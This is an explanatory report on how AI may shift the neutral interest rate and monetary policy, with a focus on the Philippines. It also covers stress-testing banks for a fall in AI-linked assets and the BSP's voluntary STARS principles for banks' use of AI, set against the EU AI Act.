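The simplest way to estimate r\* is to ask forecasters what they expect the Fed's policy rate and inflation to be in five to ten years, then subtract expected inflation from the expected policy rate. Some economists instead fit a model to past output, inflation and interest rates. If inflation keeps rising while the real interest rate is 1%, for instance, r\* is probably above 1%. Others use the prices of inflation-protected government bonds to estimate the real short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, after removing the extra return investors demand for holding a long-term bond or one that is hard to sell.

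All these methods show US r\* falling for years before 2020 and rising since then, by about one percentage point on many estimates. Their estimates of its level differ, and each has a wide margin of error. The economy is always adjusting to some shock, which makes it hard to tell whether inflation rose because the interest rate was below r\* or because oil became more expensive. When Rachel presented his paper, some in the audience suggested that the uncertainty spanned many percentage points.

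Wendy Edelberg, who interviewed Rachel, gives an example of a central bank underestimating r\*. The bank believes r\* is 0.5% and sets its real rate one percentage point higher, at 1.5%, to slow the economy. If r\* is actually 3%, the bank is strongly stimulating the economy while believing it is restraining it.

Christensen and Rudebusch tested whether AI explains the recent rise in r\*. Estimates from bond prices are available daily, so they added up the changes in r\* over the three days around each major AI model release in the first half of the 2020s. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, depending on the estimate, when they should have risen if investors thought AI would raise r\*. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the recent rise, and Fed meetings explained none of it.

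This is only weak evidence against Jefferson's argument, because investors may have expected even better models and been disappointed, or may have learned about AI gradually, between releases. Christensen and Rudebusch themselves warn that the sample is short and the estimates are imprecise, and they call the rise in r\* a puzzle.

### A worked example

The Taylor rule shows how both effects of AI enter a rate decision. A common version is:

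i = r\* + π + 0.5 × (π − π\*) + 0.5 × output gap

Here i is the policy rate, π is inflation and π\* is the inflation target. Suppose that a hypothetical central bank has a target of 3%, inflation is 3.5%, r\* is 1.5% and the output gap is zero:

i = 1.5 + 3.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.25%

The central bank's economists now conclude that AI has made the economy grow one percentage point faster for two years without their noticing. Potential output is therefore about 2% higher than they thought, and the output gap is −2%. If they also expect the faster growth to last, r\* rises by one percentage point, assuming that γ is 1.

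| What the bank believes | r\* | Output gap | Policy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has had no effect | 1.5% | 0 | 5.25% |
| Potential output is 2% higher | 1.5% | −2% | 4.25% |
| Potential output is 2% higher and will keep growing faster | 2.5% | −2% | 5.25% |
| Growth stays faster and demand has caught up | 2.5% | 0 | 6.25% |

The second row corresponds to Warsh's argument for lower rates, and the last two correspond to Jefferson's argument. The gap closes once people spend their higher incomes, but r\* stays high for as long as growth does. So even if AI justifies a lower rate at first, it may require a higher one later. With γ at 2, the rate in the third row would already be 6.25%.

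Now suppose the bank cuts its rate to 4.25% and the gain turns out to be imaginary. The real rate is 0.75%, half of r\*, so demand grows too fast and inflation rises. The bank responds, because the rule raises the rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation, but it keeps subtracting one point for spare capacity that does not exist. Inflation stops rising only when the real rate is back at r\*. This happens when the extra response to inflation cancels the mistake:

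0.5 × (π − 3) = 0.5 × 2, so π = 5%

The policy rate is then 6.5%. If the bank had been right about potential output, inflation would have returned to 3% and the rate to 4.5%. Because the bank overestimated how much AI would raise potential output, both inflation and the policy rate end up higher.

If the bank makes the opposite mistake and misses a real gain, inflation drifts down to 1% by the same calculation, and people are needlessly out of work in the meantime.

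The BSP is less exposed to either error than this hypothetical bank. AMRO fitted a formula to the BSP's past decisions, and the output gap has a weight of only about 0.1 in it. If the BSP assumed that AI had raised potential output by 2%, it would therefore lower the policy rate by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the hypothetical bank. A wrong estimate of AI's effect could still mislead the BSP through its inflation forecasts, which depend on the output gap.

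Warsh said in August that knowledge of the economy was not precise enough to rely on a Taylor rule, and that a central bank can only infer what is happening to supply. That is a fair criticism of following the rule mechanically. But a central bank that ignores the rule still has to assume something about r\* and potential output, and using the rule makes those assumptions visible.

### Would waiting for evidence delay the gains?

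Musalem thinks the Fed should restrain demand now and cut interest rates later if the productivity gains arrive. St. Louis Fed staff put the probability that the US economy was already in a period of high productivity growth at 25% in the first quarter of 2026. If the Fed tolerates inflation and the gains never come, the public may stop expecting inflation to return to target. Lenders would then demand higher long-term interest rates, so keeping the policy rate low would have made investment more expensive.

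The main objection, made in the Washington Examiner, is that high rates discourage the investment that would bring the gains. *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) tests this with a model of the US economy. Companies in the model cannot benefit from a new technology until they train their staff and reorganise their work. When the technology improves by 1%, they increase spending on training and reorganisation by about 7%. Measured productivity falls by 0.4% at first, because people are reorganising instead of producing goods. Hours worked rise by 1.4%, workers spend their extra pay, and inflation goes up.

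If the central bank responds aggressively to inflation, hours rise by only 0.6%, and the increase in inflation is about 0.2 points smaller. Companies adopt the technology at almost the same pace either way. Much of this result comes from the model's assumption that companies can hardly use the technology without the training and reorganisation, so they do nearly all of that work whatever the interest rate.

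Data on loans from large US banks suggest the same. Since early 2023, credit for investment has grown about 6% more for companies in industries that supply the AI boom than for other borrowers at the same bank, although their loan rates rose 0.4 percentage points more. This does not prove that higher rates have little effect, since strong demand for loans would raise both lending and rates. Levin describes more sensitive companies, such as CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI and depends on debt. In October, borrowing costs surged for CoreWeave and similar companies.

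The objection is therefore probably weak for companies learning to use AI and stronger for those that borrow to build data centres. Delaying data centre construction would also ease the shortage of memory chips, which is one cause of rising prices now.

In another version of the model, companies prepare for a better technology that never arrives. They then cut investment, workers lose income, and inflation falls below target. A central bank that had raised its rate during the boom would have to lower it quickly.

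### The 1990s and the 1970s

The best precedent for Warsh's argument is the late 1990s, when information technology raised US productivity growth. The Fed under Alan Greenspan recognised this and did not raise its policy rate, even though the economy seemed to be growing faster than it could sustain, and inflation fell.

It is a precedent for not raising rates, though, rather than for keeping them low. As Musalem points out, the Fed kept its policy rate above 5% while core inflation fell from about 3% towards 2%, so the real rate stayed above 3%. Today's real rate is about 0.2%, based on a policy rate of 3.75% to 4% and the 3.7% inflation that Warsh cited in August. Greenspan's Fed cut rates in 1998 because of a financial crisis that had spread from Asia to Russia and Brazil, but less than a year later it was raising them again to cool the economy. Two Fed officials at the time, Larry Meyer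 and Al Broaddus, were already stressing that higher productivity growth raises real interest rates.

Greenspan was also lucky. A recession in Asia made commodities cheap, trade was expanding, and the US government was borrowing less. Musalem says these forces are now absent or have reversed.

In the 1970s the Fed made the mistake in the worked example. Productivity growth had slowed, but economists took years to notice, so the Fed overestimated potential output and believed the economy had far more spare capacity than it did. It blamed inflation on oil. The economist Athanasios Orphanides, later governor of the Central Bank of Cyprus, found that a Taylor rule using the estimates Fed officials had at the time would have led to much the same policy as the Fed's. Bringing inflation down took a severe recession in the early 1980s, and interest rates stayed high long after inflation had begun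 to fall because people no longer trusted the Fed.

The present resembles both decades in some ways. As in the 1990s, the technology is real and improving quickly. Warsh said in August that AI had progressed faster than even its evangelists predicted, and that the two leading AI companies were selling more than $100 billion of AI services a year, over six times as much as a year earlier. US labour productivity has grown by 2.85% a year since early 2023, compared with a historical average of 2.31%, according to Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan.

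But strong demand can look like higher productivity, because companies run their machines longer and work their staff harder. After adjusting for this, Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan still find growth in total factor productivity slightly below its historical average.

The comparison with the 1970s is more worrying because inflation is well above target, partly because of an oil shock, and some officials hope that productivity will bring it down. The main difference is trust in the Fed to control inflation. Warsh said in August that medium-term inflation expectations looked broadly stable, although Musalem had warned in May that longer-term expectations were creeping up. If expectations are still stable, the Fed has more time to correct a mistake than it had in the 1970s. Neither decade's experience supports cutting rates before the productivity gains appear.

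### What changes for a small open economy

The formula for r\* suits a country that pays for investment out of its own saving. The Philippines can borrow abroad and is too small to affect world interest rates. If Filipinos expected AI to make them richer, they could borrow from foreigners to spend and invest now. This would mostly widen the current account deficit, with a smaller effect on the interest rate.

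For such a country, the neutral rate depends on what investors can earn elsewhere:

Philippine r\* = world r\* + expected yearly fall in the peso's real value + risk premium

The real value of the peso is its exchange rate adjusted for differences in inflation. The risk premium is the extra return investors want for holding Philippine assets.

Suppose world r\* is 0.5%, investors expect no real fall in the peso, and the risk premium is 1%. Philippine r\* is then 1.5%, as in the worked example. If AI raises world r\* by one percentage point but makes no Philippine company more productive, Philippine r\* still rises to 2.5%. There is no extra potential output to offset the increase, so the Taylor rule gives a policy rate of 6.25% instead of 5.25%.

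If AI also took business from Philippine call centres, investors might see the country as riskier and ask for a higher premium. Philippine r\* could then rise while growth fell, the opposite of what the formula with ρ and γ predicts.

The BSP can still set its own interest rate because it lets the peso's exchange rate move, but setting interest rates too low would weaken the peso and add to inflation.

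Decisions in Washington about AI can therefore affect the Philippines within days. The BSP's 5.5% rate is about 1.6 points above the middle of the Fed's range. If investors expect the peso to lose 1% a year against the dollar, they have about 0.6 points left as compensation for risk. If the Fed raises its rate by a quarter point on 9 December and the BSP does not follow on 17 December, that falls to less than 0.4 points. Almazora reports that Warsh said in Bangkok that most central banks were tightening at the same time and that there were "no free riders". If a small country's central bank did not join in, its currency would probably weaken.

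The BSP has to judge how AI is affecting US interest rates as well as Philippine productivity. A lasting rise in world r\* would call for a lasting rise in the BSP's own rate. If US rates are high only because data centres are temporarily adding to inflation, the BSP could raise its rate less and let the peso weaken more, although that is harder with Philippine inflation at 7.4%.

### How AI may change the effect of a rate decision

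AI may also change how quickly an interest rate change works and whom it affects. Pricing software could make prices respond sooner, but other changes could weaken the effect on spending.

In the United States, higher rates have held back home building much more than data centre construction. The largest technology companies can pay for much of their construction out of profits, while most families need a mortgage to buy a home. To slow total demand by a given amount, the Fed may have to put more pressure on housing than it would without the AI boom. The BSP could face a similar problem if electronics factories kept expanding to meet foreign orders while its rate increases held back Philippine builders and small shops.

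AI could also change who has money to spend. Zhang points out that a shift in income and wealth changes people's access to credit and how much of any extra income they spend. If more income goes to shareholders and less to workers, interest rates may affect spending more through share prices and less through wages.

Zhang says the policy rate may also work differently if AI helps non-bank lenders, such as investment funds and online credit companies, take business from banks. These lenders, Zhang says, respond more to measures aimed at long-term interest rates, such as a central bank's purchases of bonds. Banks get much of their money from deposits and short-term loans, whose cost follows the policy rate. A fund that raises money by selling ten-year bonds pays a rate that reflects what investors expect over those ten years.

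Suppose the BSP raises its rate by 0.5 points and investors expect it to reverse the increase after a year. A one-year loan becomes 0.5 points more expensive, but the average expected rate over ten years rises by only 0.05 points, so the fund's costs hardly change. If investors instead start to expect AI to raise short-term rates by one point from the third year onwards, the ten-year average rises by 0.8 points without any decision by the BSP.

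Banks still do most of the lending in the Philippines, so this effect is probably small there for now. The BSP could measure it by comparing how much banks and other lenders raised rates on new loans after its increases of 125 basis points in 2026. If other lenders passed on much less than banks did and their share of lending was growing, the BSP would need larger rate changes to get the same effect.

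## Testing the financial system for a fall in AI-linked assets

Non-bank lenders also finance much of the AI boom, often with money from banks, pension funds and insurers. A central bank therefore has to work out who would lose money if AI earned less than investors expect. On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and that trouble in one market was increasingly likely to reach others. In October the IMF had named a fall in AI-linked assets as one of three main risks to the financial system, along with cyberattacks and a jump in government bond yields.

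### How companies pay for AI

The biggest spenders are Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which investors call hyperscalers. They used to build data centres mainly with their own cash, but spending has grown so much that they borrow a rising share of it. Their bond sales passed $100 billion in 2025, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects their AI-related bonds to exceed $305 billion in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

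Hyperscalers also borrow in ways that mostly stay off their balance sheets. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion. A hyperscaler and its partners set up a separate company and put in $2 billion. That company borrows the other $8 billion, largely from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to businesses. The hyperscaler signs a long lease, and its rent repays the lenders. It often guarantees part of the debt as well. The BIS economists call this "shadow borrowing", because the hyperscaler has to keep paying much as it would on a loan. Banks also provide credit lines to these companies.

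The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments total more than $4 trillion. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of that would fall due in a crisis, because it depends on the terms of each lease and guarantee.

Suppliers also invest in their own customers. A chipmaker might buy $10 billion of shares in an AI company, which then spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023. Investors provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, and received promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. Even if the AI companies spent all the money on keeping those promises, they would need about $450 billion more from sales or new investors.

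### How a fall in expected profits would spread

If the AI company in the chipmaker example disappoints, the chipmaker sells fewer chips and its $10 billion stake loses value. Lenders to both companies then have weaker borrowers.

Something similar happened on 4 December. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was behind its internal revenue targets for the fourth quarter. SoftBank, a Japanese company that invested early in OpenAI, was up 15% in Tokyo that day before ending down 7%, according to Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

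Investors who have borrowed to buy shares make such falls worse. Take a fund with $100 of its own money and $200 of loans, all of it in AI shares. If the shares lose 10%, the fund holds $270 of shares and still owes $200, so its own money has shrunk to $70. To get back to three dollars of shares for each dollar of its own, it has to cut its holdings to $210:

sales = 270 − 3 × 70 = $60

A 10% fall has forced the investor to sell more than a fifth of its remaining holdings, which pushes prices down further. It may instead sell other assets, such as government bonds, spreading losses to markets unconnected with AI. Zhang warns that funds trading with similar AI models could all sell at once.

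Borrowers can also lose access to credit. Some private credit funds have promised to lend whenever a borrower asks. In a crisis, many borrowers would ask at once, while the funds' own investors would want their money back. A half-built data centre earns nothing, so an interruption in lending could cause the borrower on a delayed project to default.

### Does AI spending rest on real earnings?

Some investors think the high price of AI shares is justified. They see AI as an ordinary investment boom rather than a bubble, with large orders from customers who want the product. The companies at the centre of the boom have been profitable so far, and the IMF accepts that this has eased the pressure on valuations, according to 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026). The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also attributes part of the rise in share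 prices to good news about earnings.

A chipmaker's profit comes from its customers' spending. If those customers are paying with borrowed money, or with money the chipmaker invested in them, the profit is real but may not last. The best evidence against a bubble would be fast-growing revenue from hospitals, banks and other buyers outside the AI industry. There is some evidence of this, as the two leading AI companies sell more than $100 billion of services a year, according to Warsh's figure from August. That is small compared with the hyperscalers' $4 trillion of debts and commitments, although the hyperscalers will pay those over many years and also have large businesses outside AI.

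Real earnings do not prevent a fall in share prices either. A common formula values a share by the profit it will bring shareholders:

price = next year's profit per share / (required return − expected growth)

Suppose profit is $5 a share, investors require a return of 8% and they expect profit to grow 5% a year. The share is worth 5 / (0.08 − 0.05), or about $167. If they lower their growth forecast to 4%, it is worth 5 / (0.08 − 0.04), or $125. The price has dropped by a quarter, although current profit is unchanged and the company is still growing. A rise in the required return from 8% to 9% would lower the price by the same amount, so higher interest rates could lower AI share prices even if the technology succeeds.

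The timing of profits also matters, because a company that expects to earn plenty in 2032 can still default on a loan due in 2029. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, named late profits as a risk in November, while crediting AI investment with supporting the British economy, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). A central bank can check whether banks could survive a fall in AI-linked assets without first deciding whether AI is a bubble.

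### The falls of November 2026

A recent sell-off was a small version of this test. In early November the S&P 500 fell 4.4% as investors sold AI shares after US voters backed limits on data centres, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

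Two weeks later, on 20 November, the S&P 500 lost 3.7% in a day, which left it more than 10% below its 6 October peak, according to Troise and Veiga's *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026* (2026). The Nasdaq 100, an index with more technology companies, had its worst week since March 2020. Investors also sold metals, cryptocurrencies and emerging-market assets, according to Prokerala's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026).

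Shares then rebounded, with the S&P 500 making its largest weekly gain in more than a year (Sinkewicz, *Wall Street stages major comeback during Thanksgiving-shortened trading week*, 2026). The index ended November only about 2.6% lower (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound*, 2026). On 4 December AI shares were falling again. Nvidia was down 8.1% an hour before the close, but more shares in the S&P 500 had risen than fallen, so investors were not selling everything.

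The Bank of England found that hedge funds had made the November falls worse by cutting their borrowing, but that the effect on other markets was limited. This is good evidence that the system can absorb a sharp drop in share prices, but weaker evidence that it can absorb a long one. The worst week was over before many borrowers had to renew a loan, and losses on loans usually appear months after losses on shares.

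### How the losses would reach the Philippines

The Philippines has few AI companies, so its banks' direct losses on them should be small. The larger danger comes from foreign investors. A fund that has lost money in New York may sell Philippine shares and bonds to repay its own investors, even if nothing has changed in the Philippines. It then exchanges the pesos for dollars, which weakens the peso.

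New dollar debt could also become more expensive. A Philippine borrower pays roughly the US government's rate plus a risk premium, called the spread:

cost of dollar debt = US bond yield + spread

The yield on ten-year US government bonds was 5.08% on 2 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). In a panic, investors often buy US bonds, which lowers that yield, but they also demand a wider spread over it from riskier borrowers. Vamvakidis and Wu describe emerging-market spreads as still fairly narrow, which leaves plenty of room to widen. If the US yield fell from 5% to 4.5% while the spread rose from 1 point to 2.5, the total yield a riskier borrower pays would rise from 6% to 7%.

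A weaker peso adds to the cost. It closed at 62.585 to the dollar on 23 September, according to 菲律宾商报's *央行新規* (2026). Suppose it loses 10% of its value against the dollar, and a company has to renew a $100 million loan at the higher rate:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pesos per dollar | 62.6 | 69.5 |
| Interest rate | 6% | 7% |
| Debt in pesos | ₱6.26 billion | ₱6.95 billion |
| Interest per year | ₱376 million | ₱487 million |

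The company pays 30% more interest. A call centre that earns dollars could manage this fairly easily, but a property developer that collects rent in pesos might not. A Philippine bank that had lent to the developer would then lose money because of a fall in shares that the bank never owned.

Banks would also lose money on bonds. If foreigners sell peso government bonds, or the BSP raises its rate to support the peso, yields rise and the bonds banks already hold lose value. Chip exports would probably be falling at the same time, as in the investment-bust scenario, so borrowers would be weaker just as credit became more expensive.

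The BSP has foreign currency reserves to soften such a shock. In January they stood at $110.9 billion, or four times the country's short-term foreign debt, as Remolona (2026) told the Rotary Club of Manila. That implies about $28 billion of short-term debt. Suppose foreigners refused to renew any of it for a year, and also refused to finance this year's current account deficit of about $31 billion:

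28 + 31 = $59 billion

The BSP could cover that with a little over half its January reserves. But the calculation leaves out foreigners selling shares and peso bonds, and Filipinos moving their savings abroad.

### The comparison with 1997

In Bangkok, Remolona warned of a repeat of the 1997 crisis. He said foreign money had poured into what the World Bank called the "East Asian miracle" in the years before, and the crisis came "because it wasn't really a miracle". He thought officials had not made much effort since then to examine that kind of crisis.

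Krishna Srinivasan of the IMF disagreed. "We have taken (the crisis) to heart," he said, and pointed to the IMF's framework for volatile capital flows, which covers, for example, when a country should intervene in the currency market. He also said the IMF had made progress in assessing each economy's weaknesses and how trouble could spread between economies. AsiaOne's *Asia must guard against another financial crisis, Philippines central bank chief says* (2026) reports the exchange.

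The two men were partly talking about different things. A framework helps a government respond once money starts to leave, whereas Remolona was asking whether anyone was looking hard enough beforehand. A country can have good rules for intervention without knowing which of its companies owe dollars.

Some of what went wrong in 1997 is less likely now. Thailand had held the baht steady against the dollar, which encouraged companies and banks to borrow dollars as if the exchange rate could not change. When Thailand's central bank ran short of reserves and let the baht fall, those debts became far larger in baht. The peso now floats, so borrowers have more reason to hedge against a fall, and Philippine reserves are large compared with short-term debt. A floating currency spreads losses over time, but they still fall on borrowers who owe dollars without earning any.

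### How to run a stress test

A stress test calculates whether banks would still have enough capital after a shock. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Supervisors compare it with the bank's assets, after counting riskier assets more heavily:

capital ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets

Philippine banks had an average capital ratio of 16.4% in January, above the country's minimum of 10%, according to Remolona. The international Basel minimum is 8%.

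1. Choose the shock and give it numbers. For a fall in AI-linked assets these would include share prices, the peso, bond yields, chip exports and unemployment.

2. List what each bank has at stake. Loans to electronics factories are easy to find. The bank should also look for developers with dollar debts, office landlords whose tenants are call centres, and those tenants' employees who have mortgages.

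3. Estimate the losses on each kind of asset.

4. Subtract the losses from capital, recalculate the ratio and compare it with the minimum.

5. Decide what to do about banks that fail or only just pass.

Take a hypothetical bank with ₱1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and ₱164 billion of capital. It has ₱800 billion of loans. In the scenario, borrowers default on 10% of them and the bank recovers half the money:

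loan losses = 800 × 0.10 × 0.5 = ₱40 billion

It also has ₱250 billion of government bonds, which lose about 4% of their value for each percentage point that yields rise. Yields go up by 1.5 points:

bond losses = 250 × 0.04 × 1.5 = ₱15 billion

The loans cost the bank 4 points of its capital ratio and the bonds 1.5 points:

(164 − 40 − 15) / 1,000 = 10.9%

The bank passes, with 0.9 points to spare. But the Basel rules also ask banks to keep a buffer of 2.5 points above the minimum in normal times, and this bank would have used most of it. It would probably have to limit dividends. The result also depends on assumptions that nobody can be sure of:

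| Change to the example | Capital ratio afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9% |
| The bank earns ₱15 billion during the year | 12.4% |
| Risk-weighted assets rise by 10% | 9.9% |
| Borrowers default on 15% of loans instead of 10% | 8.9% |

The case in the third row could easily happen. If the peso falls, the bank's dollar loans are worth more in pesos, and borrowers in trouble may count as riskier. The supervisor should therefore publish the assumptions with the result, or at least show how much each one could change before the bank failed.

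The IMF ran a much larger test in 2026, applying a severe scenario to banks around the world. Most passed, but banks holding 22% of global banking assets ended below their regulatory limits, up from 18% a year earlier.

### What a stress test misses

The BSP has to test each bank separately, because an average can hide weak banks. If two banks of the same size have ratios of 20% and 12.8%, their average is 16.4%. If both lose 5.5 points, the average falls to 10.9%, which looks comfortable, but the second bank has only 7.3% and needs rescuing.

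A simple test also assumes that banks do nothing while they lose money. A bank at 10.9% would be more likely to stop making new loans to stay above the minimum. If many banks did this, healthy companies would lose credit, some would default, and every bank would have further losses. Banks that sold the same government bonds to raise cash would lower the price each of them received.

A bank can have enough capital and still fail if depositors withdraw cash faster than it can sell assets. Philippine banks looked able to meet withdrawals in January, when their liquidity ratio was 180% against a standard of 100%.

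Many of the losses would also begin outside banks. The Bank of England is running an exercise with both banks and investors that follows stress through private credit and similar markets. This is the right approach for AI because it is important to know what funds and insurers would do when their lenders asked for money. However, it takes a lot of information, and a Philippine supervisor could not require a foreign private credit fund to take part.

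The starting figure may also be too favourable. In June 2026 the BSP let banks leave certain unrealised losses on peso government bonds out of their reported capital (Ta-Asan, 2026, *BSP eases rules as Middle East tensions shake markets*). The relief runs until the end of 2026 (Magsaysay, 2026, *BSP eases capital rules amid market volatility*). If the relief covered all the bond losses in the example, the bank would report 12.4% instead of 10.9%.

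The BSP wanted banks to keep lending. A bank that holds a government bond until it matures gets its money back, so there is a case against making it cut lending because of a temporary fall in the bond's price. But a bank that needs cash has to sell at the lower price and take the loss. Silicon Valley Bank in California collapsed this way in 2023. The rating agency Moody's called the BSP's capital relief "credit negative", according to Daily Tribune's *Moody’s calls BSP bank capital relief ‘credit negative’* (2026). In a stress test, at least, the BSP should count every loss, including any that banks may leave out of their published accounts.

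### Interest rates or capital rules?

A central bank that thinks a boom has gone too far can raise its interest rate to slow the boom, or make banks hold more capital so that they survive when it ends.

Higher interest rates have the advantage of making borrowing more expensive for hedge funds, private credit funds and technology companies alike, and nobody can avoid them by moving a loan from a bank to a fund. Capital rules for banks miss much of the AI boom because loans can move this way, and rules that are too strict may push even more lending into places that supervisors can't see.

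But a rate rise also hurts home buyers and small businesses that have nothing to do with AI. A rise large enough to discourage investors who expect to double their money might cause the recession it was meant to prevent. Higher rates would also cut the value of the bonds that banks hold.

Capital rules can be more precise. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend extra capital requirements for banks' exposures to AI, private credit and other non-bank finance, and limits on how concentrated those exposures can be. For example, a bank with a 10% minimum capital requirement needs ₱10 million of capital for a ₱100 million loan that counts in full. If the supervisor counted loans to data-centre companies at 150%, the bank would need ₱15 million for a loan of the same size, so it could still lend but its owners would have more to lose.

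Supervisors can also require banks to build up a general capital buffer in good times and release it in bad ones. In July, the Bank of England kept its buffer at 2% of risk-weighted assets. It could lower that requirement in a crisis so that banks could absorb losses without cutting lending.

The objection to capital requirements is that they may restrict lending, including to useful projects. The Bank of England takes this seriously. In a December 2025 report, it warned about AI valuations but also reduced British banks' capital requirements for the first time since the 2008 crisis, according to The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending*. It judged that the banks already had enough capital.

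For the BSP, capital rules are a better tool than the policy rate, which has almost no influence on the price of Nvidia shares or data centre construction in Texas. Raising the rate could also attract foreign money that investors later withdraw in a panic. The BSP should set the rate for Philippine inflation, and respond to a fall in AI shares only as far as a weaker peso or lower exports changes the outlook. That could be a difficult decision, because a weaker peso is a reason to raise the rate and lower exports are a reason to cut it. It would be easier if banks had plenty of capital, since the BSP could then raise the rate with less fear of causing bank failures.

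The BSP is considering changes to its capital rules that could significantly raise banks' reported ratios. *BSP capital reforms to lift bank buffers* (Ta-Asan, 2026) reports that Fitch, another rating agency, does not expect this to make the banks safer, because they are likely to use the extra room for new loans. If new rules reduced the example bank's risk-weighted assets from ₱1,000 billion to ₱900 billion, its ratio would rise to 18.2% without any new capital. If it then lent another ₱100 billion, counted in full, the ratio would return to 16.4%. With the same default rate, the bank would lose ₱45 billion on its larger loan book instead of ₱40 billion, and would end the stress test at 10.4% instead of 10.9%.

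## Supervising the AI that banks and traders use

A Philippine bank that owns no AI shares can still lose money because of AI. Its loan-scoring system may approve borrowers who won't repay, or criminals may use AI to break into its accounts. For years the BSP dealt with these risks mainly through its general rules on technology. On 24 June 2026 it added principles specifically for AI in Memorandum M-2026-031.

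### What the BSP asks of banks

The BSP calls its five principles STARS, after their initials. The Manila Times' *BSP readies banks for wider AI use* (2026) and Fintech News Philippines describe each one.

| Principle | What a bank should do |
|---|---|
| Sustainability | Use energy-efficient computing, reduce electronic waste and train staff |
| Transparency | Keep a central list of its AI systems, document them and disclose when AI influences a decision |
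| Accountability | Keep people responsible for decisions, with clear roles from technical staff up to the board |
| Responsibility | Guard against biased data, respect privacy and avoid excluding vulnerable groups |
| Security | Test systems against attacks and monitor them for bias and false answers |

The BSP also divides the life of an AI system into five stages and recommends controls for each. A hypothetical bank that wants AI to score loan applications might go through them like this:

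1. Planning. The bank decides that the system may recommend a refusal but that only a loan officer may refuse.

2. Development. It trains the system on past loans and checks that they include enough rural borrowers.

3. Validation. A team that did not build the system tests it on loans it has not seen before.

4. Deployment. The bank tells applicants that it uses AI and gives them someone to complain to.

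5. Monitoring. It compares the system's predictions with what borrowers later do.

Suppose the system predicted that 5% of a bank's city borrowers and 10% of its rural borrowers would default, and a year later 5% of each group had defaulted. The system overestimated the rural borrowers' risk, so the bank has probably turned away other rural applicants who would have repaid. The bank has no repayment record for the people it refused, so to check, it would need to review some refusals by hand or lend to a small sample of borderline applicants.

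Many banks will buy AI instead of building it, so the principles also cover outside suppliers. Under what the BSP calls shared responsibility, each party answers for what it can control. The supplier of a loan-scoring system controls its training and updates, while the bank decides which applicants to use it for and whether staff can overrule it. If the supplier changes the system in March, the bank can no longer rely on its tests from January, so the contract should require notice of changes and allow time for new tests.

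### How can voluntary principles set a minimum?

The principles are voluntary and nonbinding, but they also represent the BSP's "minimum supervisory expectations", according to SunStar's *BSP issues AI guidelines for financial firms*. These descriptions are easier to reconcile because the BSP says AI also falls under its framework for managing information technology risk, which is binding and covers security, outsourcing and project management.

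Ignoring the principles therefore breaks no rule, but an examiner can use them to judge whether a bank meets the rules that are binding. For example, a bank that cannot list its AI systems will struggle to show that it controls its outsourcing. Lawyers seem to have noticed this. DivinaLaw's *Legal Watch* (2026) recommends that institutions write their own AI policies, but uses mandatory wording when it says they "shall implement necessary risk interventions" at every stage.

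This works less well for risks that the older rules do not cover. In 2025 Plabasan, a BSP official, said existing regulations dealt with most of the risks of AI. New rules would clarify those regulations and cover the remaining "20 percent", particularly bias, accuracy and ethical use, according to Inquirer's *BSP drafting new rules to temper risks from AI*. The BSP has now addressed that 20 percent with principles it cannot directly enforce. It may still go further, since it has said it will issue regulations when necessary, according to Cigaral's *BSP sets AI governance framework for banks*.

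### The case for binding rules

The European Union chose binding rules. Its AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud.

| | BSP principles | EU AI Act, for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Law |
| Check before use | Independent team reviews the system | Developer must assess and document that it meets the Act's requirements |
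| Human oversight | Expected | Required |
| Rights of a refused applicant | Bank should disclose the use of AI | Can demand an explanation of AI's role in the decision |
| Penalty | None of its own | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company |

Binding rules help refused loan applicants most, because applicants cannot enforce a principle. The rules also protect banks that pay for independent testing. Without such rules, a competitor that skips the testing can offer cheaper loans until something goes wrong.

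The argument for voluntary principles is that AI changes faster than legislation, and that a rural bank with one chatbot does not need the controls of a national bank with a hundred systems. The EU's timetable supports the first point. Its requirements for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

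Other authorities have also preferred guidance. In June, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, sought comments on the nonbinding practices in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Singapore's central bank has proposed more detailed guidelines, with controls that cover an AI system from inception to retirement, according to Hogan Lovells. It took comments until the end of January 2026 and then began reviewing them, Rajah & Tann Asia reports.

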